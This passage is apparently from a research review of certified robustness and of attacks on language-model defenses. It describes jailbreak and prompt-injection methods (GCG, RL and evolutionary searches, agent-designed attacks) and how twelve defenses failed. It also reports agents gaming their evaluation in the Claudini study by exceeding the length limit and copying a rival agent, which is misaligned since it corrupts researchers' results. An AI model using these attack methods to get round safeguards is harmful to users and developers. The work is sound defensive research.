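With σ at 0.25, even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound on that answer's probability is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4.4/255. A budget of 8/255 needs a radius of 1.74. At the same σ, the network would have to err on fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion, and confirming this would take about four trillion copies without an error. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported (15 seconds for 100,000 copies), that would take about 19 years for one image.

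Tripling the noise to σ = 0.75 would give the same radius with p at 0.99, but the extra noise hides much of the picture and makes a high p harder to achieve. The ImageNet results show this tradeoff. At a radius of 0.5, the best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. Because an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 input values, a radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness within an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.33/255.

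Classifying an ImageNet image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain often by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with a perturbation within the certified radius.

### Certified and empirical accuracy on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy is about 33 percentage points lower than the best accuracy under attack. The certified figure comes from the comparison by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, and the figure under attack is the leaderboard result discussed earlier.

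| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's top model | 93.68% | 73.71% | None reported |
| SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded network | 54.84% | Not reported | 40.39% |
| Best certified ReLU network in the comparison | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Adversarially trained network of the same design | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |

Loose proofs explain little of this gap. For the certified ReLU network, proven accuracy is less than a point below accuracy under attack, so a perfect verifier could hardly raise its score. Making a network easy to certify lowers accuracy more. SortNet gets fewer unaltered images right than the leaderboard's top model gets right under attack, though the top model also has the advantage of being much larger and having far more training data. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*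 (2026) likewise treats Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders in certified accuracy at this budget.

The drawback is smaller at small budgets. At 2/255, the best certified network in the comparison classified 79.21% of unaltered images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 65.08%, close to its 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Larger networks have improved certified accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a network with a clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The 73.71% on the leaderboard is for a far larger budget. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 allows a change of only 0.65/255 in each. On ImageNet, the *LipNeXt* network with two billion parameters had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues had reached 37% at that radius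 in 2019, on a sample of 500 images, but their guarantee holds only with high probability and needs 100,000 runs per image.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one input and its surroundings. A certified accuracy of 40% is an estimate of how often similar images will get a certificate, but each new image needs its own calculation. A deployed system also has to certify the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If smoothing gives that image a certified radius of 0.58, an attacker who changed the original by less than 0.58 did not change the answer. But an attacker who changed it by 2 may have produced an image for which a wrong answer is certified.

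The certified answer can also be wrong without any attack. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical classifier that ignores the image and gives the same answer 75% of the time. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 would certify every image at a radius of about 0.17, yet on CIFAR-10 the answer would be right for only one image in ten. Testers can use the labels to exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy, but a deployed system has no labels to show which certificates apply to wrong answers.

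Certificates for ℓp budgets usually give no useful protection against rotations and other geometric changes, which can alter many pixels greatly. Researchers can directly certify robustness to some of these changes, but only within narrow limits so far. One benchmark in the verification competition tests robustness to small camera movements, with example limits of a hundredth of a millimeter and 0.00025 degrees.

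Rounding errors in software can invalidate a certificate even when the mathematics is right, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for perturbations inside the certified radius that changed the classifier's answer because of rounding. Under what they call a weak threat model, they succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% on a neural network. They propose computing certificates with intervals that allow for rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also covers certificates for networks that run with rounded numbers.

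Some failures are larger than rounding errors. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that another team found in the reference software for GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz-bounded networks. The software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded on more images than the certificates allowed. A common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant can cause this kind of error because it approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives a constant that is too small, which makes the certified radius too large.

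In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed verifier 94 times, and an early-stage program 955 times. Earlier competitions had allowed small numerical errors in counterexamples, so a proof of robustness and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report stricter rules for 2026, but say rounding can still affect the verdict in borderline cases.

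### The dispute over certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They worry that people will take the word "guarantee" to mean a system is safe, and neglect other protections. They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, and recommend sharing certificates only with trusted users. That restriction would do little against a white-box attacker, who could compute the certificates without being given them.

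They accept the objection that a partial guarantee still improves security, but think the false confidence it creates could outweigh the benefit. They also address the objection that certification research is meant for specialists who understand its limits, replying that other people will rely on its claims too as the technology spreads.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had made the case for certification two years earlier. It treats resistance to small ℓp changes as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses, and argues that certificates end the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defense. This is compatible with much of what Cullen and colleagues say, because a system can meet a minimal requirement and still be insecure. There is also little serious dispute about the technical limits. Brau and colleagues, who favor certification, say that a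 certificate shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct.

### Certificates for language models

Certificates for language models exist, but they cover much less than users might expect. SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its guarantee for an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request. The guarantee assumes that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of that string change. If α is the probability that a copy has at least k such changes, the probability that the defense holds with N copies is

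$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. But the assumption is about the attacker's prompt, which the defender cannot inspect in advance, whereas smoothing for images requires no assumption about the attack except its size.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because attacks become gradually less successful as more characters change. It proposed the weaker assumption that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes (ε here is a probability, not a budget). If ε is 0.2 in the example, each copy resists the attack with probability at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the guarantee for ten copies drops to 89%. The defender still has to estimate ε from known attacks, so a new kind of attack could invalidate the guarantee.

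Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, offer a certificate that covers up to a limited number of changed positions in a prompt. Their method keeps the structural part of the prompt fixed, randomly removes pieces of the rest, and combines the results. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis of smoothing defenses in general and a defense that needs only black-box access.

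Other certificates cover small text classifiers. One benchmark in the verification competition has two networks, each with one hidden layer of 128 units. One detects questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other handles medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box of values that encloses the lists for reworded versions of the sentence. The proof does not cover the language model or rewordings that fall outside the box. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and Brau and colleagues know of none with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

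A certificate for a few changed characters or positions also does not cover everything a jailbreak attacker can do. The attacker can write an entirely new prompt instead of making small changes to one that the model refuses.

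## Language-model defenses under fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

There are two main kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get something the developer wants the model to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while working for an honest user. A successful injection usually harms that user, for example by making the model send private data to a stranger or delete files.

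Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different tests. A jailbreak prompt doesn't need to look innocent, but an injected instruction may have to get past filters and human readers. Testers can often check directly whether an injection worked, for example by looking at whether an AI agent sent the email the attacker wanted. A jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is harmful, and testers usually rely on an automated judge to decide that, which can be wrong.

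### Why image attacks work poorly on text

PGD can change an image in steps as small as the attacker likes, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), with nothing halfway between one token and another. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient usually leads to a list that matches no token.

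The best-known way around this is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for the tokens in the attacker's text, runs the model on a batch of them, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ such strings.

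The attacker also needs something to optimize, and no formula measures how harmful a text is. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model that begins its answer with harmful words tends to continue in the same way. Attackers therefore usually aim for a chosen opening, the tokens t₁ to t_T, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\big(t_i \mid c(x),\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)$$

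Here x is the attacker's text, c(x) is the whole input that contains it, and p is the probability the model assigns to each target token. The loss is low when the model is likely to produce the chosen opening. It measures harm only indirectly, because a model can produce that opening and then nothing useful to the attacker, or give a harmful answer that starts differently.

Text also lacks a natural perturbation budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that image researchers needed a budget because changing the input enough can change the right answer. A model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the prompt says, so researchers let the attacker write anything. This makes the attacker much stronger and leaves it unclear what should count as an attack. For instance, a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful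 passage the user supplied would succeed but reveal no new weakness.

### Text attacks that missed known solutions

In 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues examined whether existing text attacks were good enough to test a language model. They tried two, called ARCA and GBDA, and let each change up to 30 tokens to make a model produce toxic words. When the attacker's tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, but in only 8% on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output. GBDA succeeded in 16% and 1% of cases, respectively. The low rates on Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

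Carlini and colleagues tested attacks on cases that they knew had a solution. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different short strings of tokens in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. They chose a target output that only about one string in a million produced. An attack passed if it found any string of the same length that produced the target. The test for image attacks with guaranteed adversarial examples uses the same idea.

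ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to change, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The researchers ran the test only on GPT-2, because brute force took too much compute on larger models, and the targets were rare outputs rather than toxic ones. But if an attack fails on about nine in ten cases known to have a solution on an easy model, its failure on a harder model can't support a claim that the harder model is safe.

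Attacks were more successful on models that also accept images. Carlini and colleagues used ordinary PGD to adjust the pixels of an image until the model began its answer with a chosen toxic phrase, and this worked every time on all four models they tried. Some of these models were built on Vicuna, a chatbot that had resisted the text attacks. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack could do the same.

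### Twelve defenses attacked again

Two years later, most developers still tested their defenses weakly, using either fixed lists of prompts that had worked on earlier models or a general-purpose attack such as GCG, run with little computing power and not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere put more effort into attacking twelve published defenses.

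Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that screen text for signs of an attack.

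The remaining two defenses depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. MELON runs an agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent tries to take the same actions, they probably came from the untrusted text, so MELON raises an alarm.

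Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks using four methods. Each method generates candidate attacks, scores them and uses the best to produce new ones, but the feedback differs between methods.

- The gradient search was GCG, which needs white-box access. They used it only on RPO.
- In reinforcement learning, the attacker is itself a language model. It submits a candidate, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on a task, training adjusts the attacker toward what scored well. The score usually reflected how probable the desired output was, so the attacker could tell whether it was getting closer before anything succeeded.
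- The evolutionary search keeps a pool of past attempts. It shows some of them to a language model, along with the target's reactions, and asks for improved versions. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, since a bare yes or no would leave the search almost blind. It could make up to 800 queries per task.
- More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions as it worked and then revise their text, but they did not know whether a defense was running.

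The reinforcement-learning attack had a 100% success rate against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Against RPO, it had a 98% success rate and GCG had 96%. With Data Sentinel in place, the attacker still got the model to do a different task from the one it was given, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. Data Sentinel's makers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Attacks on Meta SecAlign reportedly succeeded in 2% of cases on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which agents handle messages, travel bookings and files. The evolutionary search succeeded against it on 96% of 80 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows results for the other AgentDojo defenses on two underlying models. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo, and all percentages are shares of tasks.

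| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
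| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A developer who tested any of these defenses on that model with the same attack would have measured perfect security, but the result would not have shown whether the defense worked.

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses offer no improvement in robustness over an undefended model. The adaptive results for Gemini fit this claim, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain it. The search is less dependable, because its results vary a lot between runs and the researchers ran it only once per task. Spotlighting may therefore give GPT-5 Mini some protection, though far less than the fixed attack suggested.

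PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39% because the filter also blocks a lot of harmless material. It might stop fewer attacks if its makers tuned it to a tolerable rate of false alarms. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most published evaluations leave out false alarms, so a defense that stops 95% of attacks can look good even if it blocks 40% of legitimate actions.

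The results for MELON give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps a defense. On the Llama 3.3 model, the search succeeded in 76% of tasks without information about the defense and in 95% with the paper and implementation details. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points, even though MELON relies on secret information.

### People against the automated search

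The competition and the evolutionary search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defense and a model. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one human competitor succeeded in every one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that automated methods cannot yet replace human attackers.

The comparison somewhat favors the people, because up to 500 of them tried each scenario while the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. If each run of the search had an independent 69% chance of success on every scenario, four runs would find an attack in 99% of cases (1 − 0.31⁴). Its failures are probably concentrated in certain scenarios, so the real gain would be smaller, but more runs would likely still narrow the gap between people and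 machines.

Although attacks succeeded in all scenarios, fewer than 1% of the individual submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting succeeded. Both figures are attack success rates, but the lower one describes a typical attempt, while the 100% describes what a large group can achieve with many attempts. The 100% figure is closer to the situation of a company whose product anyone can attack.

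Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. This proved necessary because, in the tests on StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker at one point learned to raise its score in a way that had little to do with how well the defense worked.

They also left out "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides what actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add new ones. The attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The result that all twelve defenses failed therefore does not extend to these systems, though they suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing the broader type of defense that restricts an agent's actions instead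 of trying to recognize attacks. It treats the resistance of such defenses to a strong, optimized attack as an open question.

### Adaptive tests of very different strength

Many newer papers report adaptive attacks, but the attacks they call adaptive vary widely. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent and starts over for each page and defense. Nasr and colleagues' search could make 800 queries.

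*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an adaptive-attack benchmark that anyone can run at low cost. Its attacker is a language model that is given a ranked list of earlier attempts, reasons about why they did well or badly, and writes a new one. The only feedback it receives is each attempt's success rate, with no information about which defense is running. Attackers rarely know what the user will ask, so the benchmark scores each injection over several user requests that lead the agent to the same text.

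PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Of the five defenses that had stopped almost all the fixed attacks on that model, only Progent, which limits the actions an agent may take, remained effective against the adaptive ones. Attacks worked much better when the user let the text determine what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do whatever a message requires. A test with only precise requests would therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

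Ma and colleagues criticize Nasr and colleagues' attacks as neither reproducible nor scalable, because people often helped generate them. This criticism is only partly fair, since automated searches produced most of the headline results. But the reinforcement-learning attacker started from a private model without safety training that outsiders can't use.

AutoDojo's convenience seems to make it a weaker attack. *CoDeL* (2026), which proposes its own defense, reports that AutoDojo succeeded 18.9% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had measured a 96% success rate against the same defense. The tasks and settings differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the lower figure alone would make the defense look much stronger. The developers of another defense, *APEX* (2026), tried AutoDojo but left it out of their results because it hardly improved on the original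 attacks on their model. They disclosed this, which is better than presenting the result as evidence of robustness.

An attack aimed at a defense can be weaker than one developed for a different target. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a defense that reduces how much parts of a model attend to untrusted text. They tested it on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with RL-Hammer, a reinforcement-learning attack that needs only black-box access. The table gives the highest success rate of any attacker they trained.

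| System | Fixed attack | Best RL-Hammer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B without a defense | 0% | 97% |
| With SecAlign training | 0% | 85% |
| With Heads of Security | 0% | 10% |

The fixed attack showed no difference between the three systems. The 10% success rate against Heads of Security came from an attacker trained against the SecAlign version, while an attacker trained against Heads of Security itself succeeded only 3% of the time. Shilov and colleagues think this second attacker did worse because it almost never succeeded in training and so got too little feedback to learn from. A tester who used only that attacker would have reported 3% instead of 10%.

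They then let an AI agent develop a white-box attack specifically for their defense, over 50 rounds. With enough computation, this attack succeeded on more than half of the test cases, though reaching 50% took about three times as much computation as on the undefended model. The defense therefore makes successful attacks harder to find, but much less so than the low RL-Hammer score suggested.

### AI agents as evaluators

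If AI agents can reliably break defenses, developers could test every defense against a capable attacker. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests agents on image defenses. It has 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it cuts a defended model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. The first agents broke up to 75% of the course defenses but at most 21% of the published ones.

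The agent that did best on real defenses mostly got stuck on programming. It got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Giving an agent the published attack on a defense did not help much.

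The conference version that Carlini and colleagues published that July has higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defenses, and a combination of the best agents broke 87% and 37%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but less than half as well on the real defenses, so exercise scores were a poor predictor of success on real code.

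These figures are well out of date. The project's online results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Programming was the main obstacle, so 2026 models would probably score much higher.

### Agents that design attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the more ambitious task of writing an algorithm that produces attacks, as a researcher would to improve on GCG, rather than attacking one defense. The agent starts with the code and results of more than 30 existing methods. In each round, it proposes a new method, runs it with a fixed amount of computation, and checks how low the loss went.

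In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack methods on three small models unrelated to the final target. The attacks had to make these models output ten random tokens, which rules out shortcuts based on meaning. The researchers then tried the best method on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, using 50 new instructions. The attacker had to make the model answer with one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The method succeeded on all 50, while the best existing method, even after an automatic search for better settings, succeeded on 82%.

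The agents also attacked a safety filter from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. The best existing method got 47.5% of 40 harmful requests past it, and the agents' methods got 75% and 80% past it in two runs. The conference abstract of the study, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, gives different figures, with 40% for the agents' methods and at most 10% for existing ones.

The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. They did much worse without the library of earlier methods. They also cheated at times. After about 95 rounds on the safety filter, Claude began lengthening the attack text beyond the limit and trying many random starting points, which lowered the reported loss but did not help on new requests. In another run, an agent copied from a competing agent on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop it and restart from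 an earlier point.

*Claudini* argues that such automated search should be the minimum standard for testing any defense, and that a defense that can't survive it can't credibly be called robust. Heads of Security is good evidence for the first part. Its black-box result of 10% looked excellent, but the agent-designed attack showed that successful attacks existed for most test cases. However, several of its makers had also worked on *Claudini*, and their agent started from that study's best attack, so it is less clear how well the approach works for developers with no experience of attacks.

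*Claudini*'s methods require gradients, so they apply only when the tester has the model's weights. Their success shows that adversarial inputs exist, but it does not refute a claim limited to attackers who can only send queries. A black-box search like the one Nasr and colleagues used better fits the threat model of a service that keeps its model private. They had already reached 96% against Meta SecAlign with that approach, on a task that required the agent to carry out a harmful action, not just print a word.

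Surviving such a search would also be weak evidence that a defense is robust. People found attacks in all of the roughly nine scenarios where the evolutionary search had failed. Agents can also waste effort on cheating, and developers who run the test themselves have little incentive to notice. An automated search is a reasonable minimum if developers publish the compute, the number of rounds and the feedback the agent received, and first show that the same setup defeats a weaker defense.

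### The dispute over progress

Rando and colleagues doubt that research in this area is making progress. They note that a decade of work has not solved even the simple problem of small image perturbations, and argue that the problems researchers now study are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote this paper as well as the planted-attack study, the study of twelve defenses and *AutoAdvExBench*, which means that much of the evidence comes from the same group as the argument.

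Robustness is harder to define for language models because there is no set limit on how much an attacker may change the input and no formula for harm. It is harder to achieve because no algorithm reliably finds the worst attack, so developers train models against attacks they already know. It is harder to evaluate because companies change their models without notice, which can make a result impossible to reproduce. It is also hard to measure how much a defense reduces a model's usefulness, since no single test covers everything a general-purpose model is used for, and a model can appear safe by refusing nearly everything.

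Some developers try to defend against more than prompts by building models that stay harmless even if an attacker trains them further. This gives the attacker strictly more power than in any test on images. Others want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which is called "unlearning". The term originally meant removing the influence of one training example, which can be done exactly. Now the aim may be to remove everything about biological weapons but keep the rest of biology, and nobody has precisely defined success.

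Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views:

- Research may look harder because it has finally turned from toy problems to real ones. They accept that the field could have chosen simpler problems for language models too, such as jailbreaks of limited length, and mostly did not.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to say what the model must never do.
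- Several layers of safeguards might make failures rare enough. They agree that this has protected users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are harder to attack. They grant that this may be true in general but think it describes the average case, while most models still produce harmful output under a determined attack.

They recommend that papers state whether they aim to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding, and that work of the second kind stick to precisely defined problems. *Claudini* supports this advice. Making a model output chosen tokens is a precisely defined problem, and progress on it is easy to see. In 2023, the best text attack solved 11% of the planted cases on GPT-2, while the 2026 methods succeeded every time on a much larger model that its makers had trained to resist attacks.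 However, this progress in attacks makes the older claims about defenses look worse.

Prompt injection also fits the pessimistic account less well than jailbreaking does. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear and that an environment such as AgentDojo can measure whether an attack achieves it. Finding the strongest attack remains difficult.

Fairly good evidence now supports the fourth opposing view. In Nasr and colleagues' tests without a defense, the search succeeded on every task with Gemini 2.5 Pro and needed a median of 13 queries. With GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded on 75% of tasks, and the median was 58 queries even with failed tasks excluded. Shilov and colleagues report that RL-Hammer had earlier reached success rates of up to 92% on GPT-5 series models. The attacker they trained against the newer GPT-5.6 Luna reached 36%.

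The same recipe therefore achieves less against a newer model, and attackers who rely on it will need more resources. It is harder to say how much more robust the model has become, because part of the drop from 92% to 36% may come from a weaker attacker. An attacker trained against a resistant target has fewer successes to learn from, as happened with Heads of Security.

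## How attacks on language models are scored

Two testers can run the same attack on the same model and report very different attack success rates. The rate depends on which harmful requests they try, how many attempts they allow, how randomly the model picks its words, who or what judges the answers, and how they combine several attempts into one result. A common version counts a request as a success if any attempt at it succeeds:

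$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J \text{ accepts at least one of the } K \text{ answers to request } i\,\big]$$

Here n is the number of requests, K is the number of attempts per request, and J is the judge. The score is a share of requests, not of attempts, so it can be high even when almost every attempt fails, as happened in the study of twelve broken defenses.

### Repeated attempts

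If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. But this calculation applies to a single request, and requests differ. Suppose an attack always works on one request in 100 and never works on the others. Its success rate across all requests is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. The table also includes a case between these two.

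| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2% for half of the requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% for one request in 100, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these three models, so the tester has to repeat the attempts and report how the rate grows.

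Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, as written and with no attack. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, at the default setting of a popular program for running models, their strictest judge counted at least one success for 50% of the requests. If every request had the same chance of success, about 0.7% per answer would produce that result, and testing each request once would still produce no successes about 71% of the time.

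Scores also depend on the sampling settings, mainly the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 different settings. The success rate for single answers stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. A higher temperature made success less likely for many requests, but it gave others a small chance of success where they had had almost none, and even a small chance can produce a success over repeated attempts.

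The number of attempts can change which attack scores higher. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first measured a 64% success rate for an attack that rewrites the request and 32% for one that wraps it in a story. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request, and the story attack only one. When they allowed each up to five, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the story attack 66%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

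### What judges count as success

The simplest scoring method searches the model's answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many successes counted this way were useless to an attacker. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into a rarely used language succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an example from that paper, the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent and contained no usable instructions.

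They built a judge, also called StrongREJECT, that asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. After rescaling the last two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. To test the judges, five people rated 1,361 answers, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares some of the judges with the median human rating. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means the order tended to be reversed.

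| Judge | Average score minus human score | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4, asked how harmful the answer is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a model trained as a judge | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The scores are inflated partly because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to a model that no longer had any safety training, so there were no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of this model's answers, and they similarly lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A few jailbreaks still worked very well, and an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on each of the three safety-trained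 models tested.

An attack's measured success rate can still depend heavily on how the answers are judged. For attacks that use rare languages, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 96.0% with a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a model following the StrongREJECT instructions. This type of attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers were merely translations of the request back into English.

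*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six current judges on two sets of answers that people had labeled. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores each one, did best on both sets, and StrongREJECT came second. JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed answers as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. The makers of JADES had built the first set, but the second came from the makers of a rival judge.

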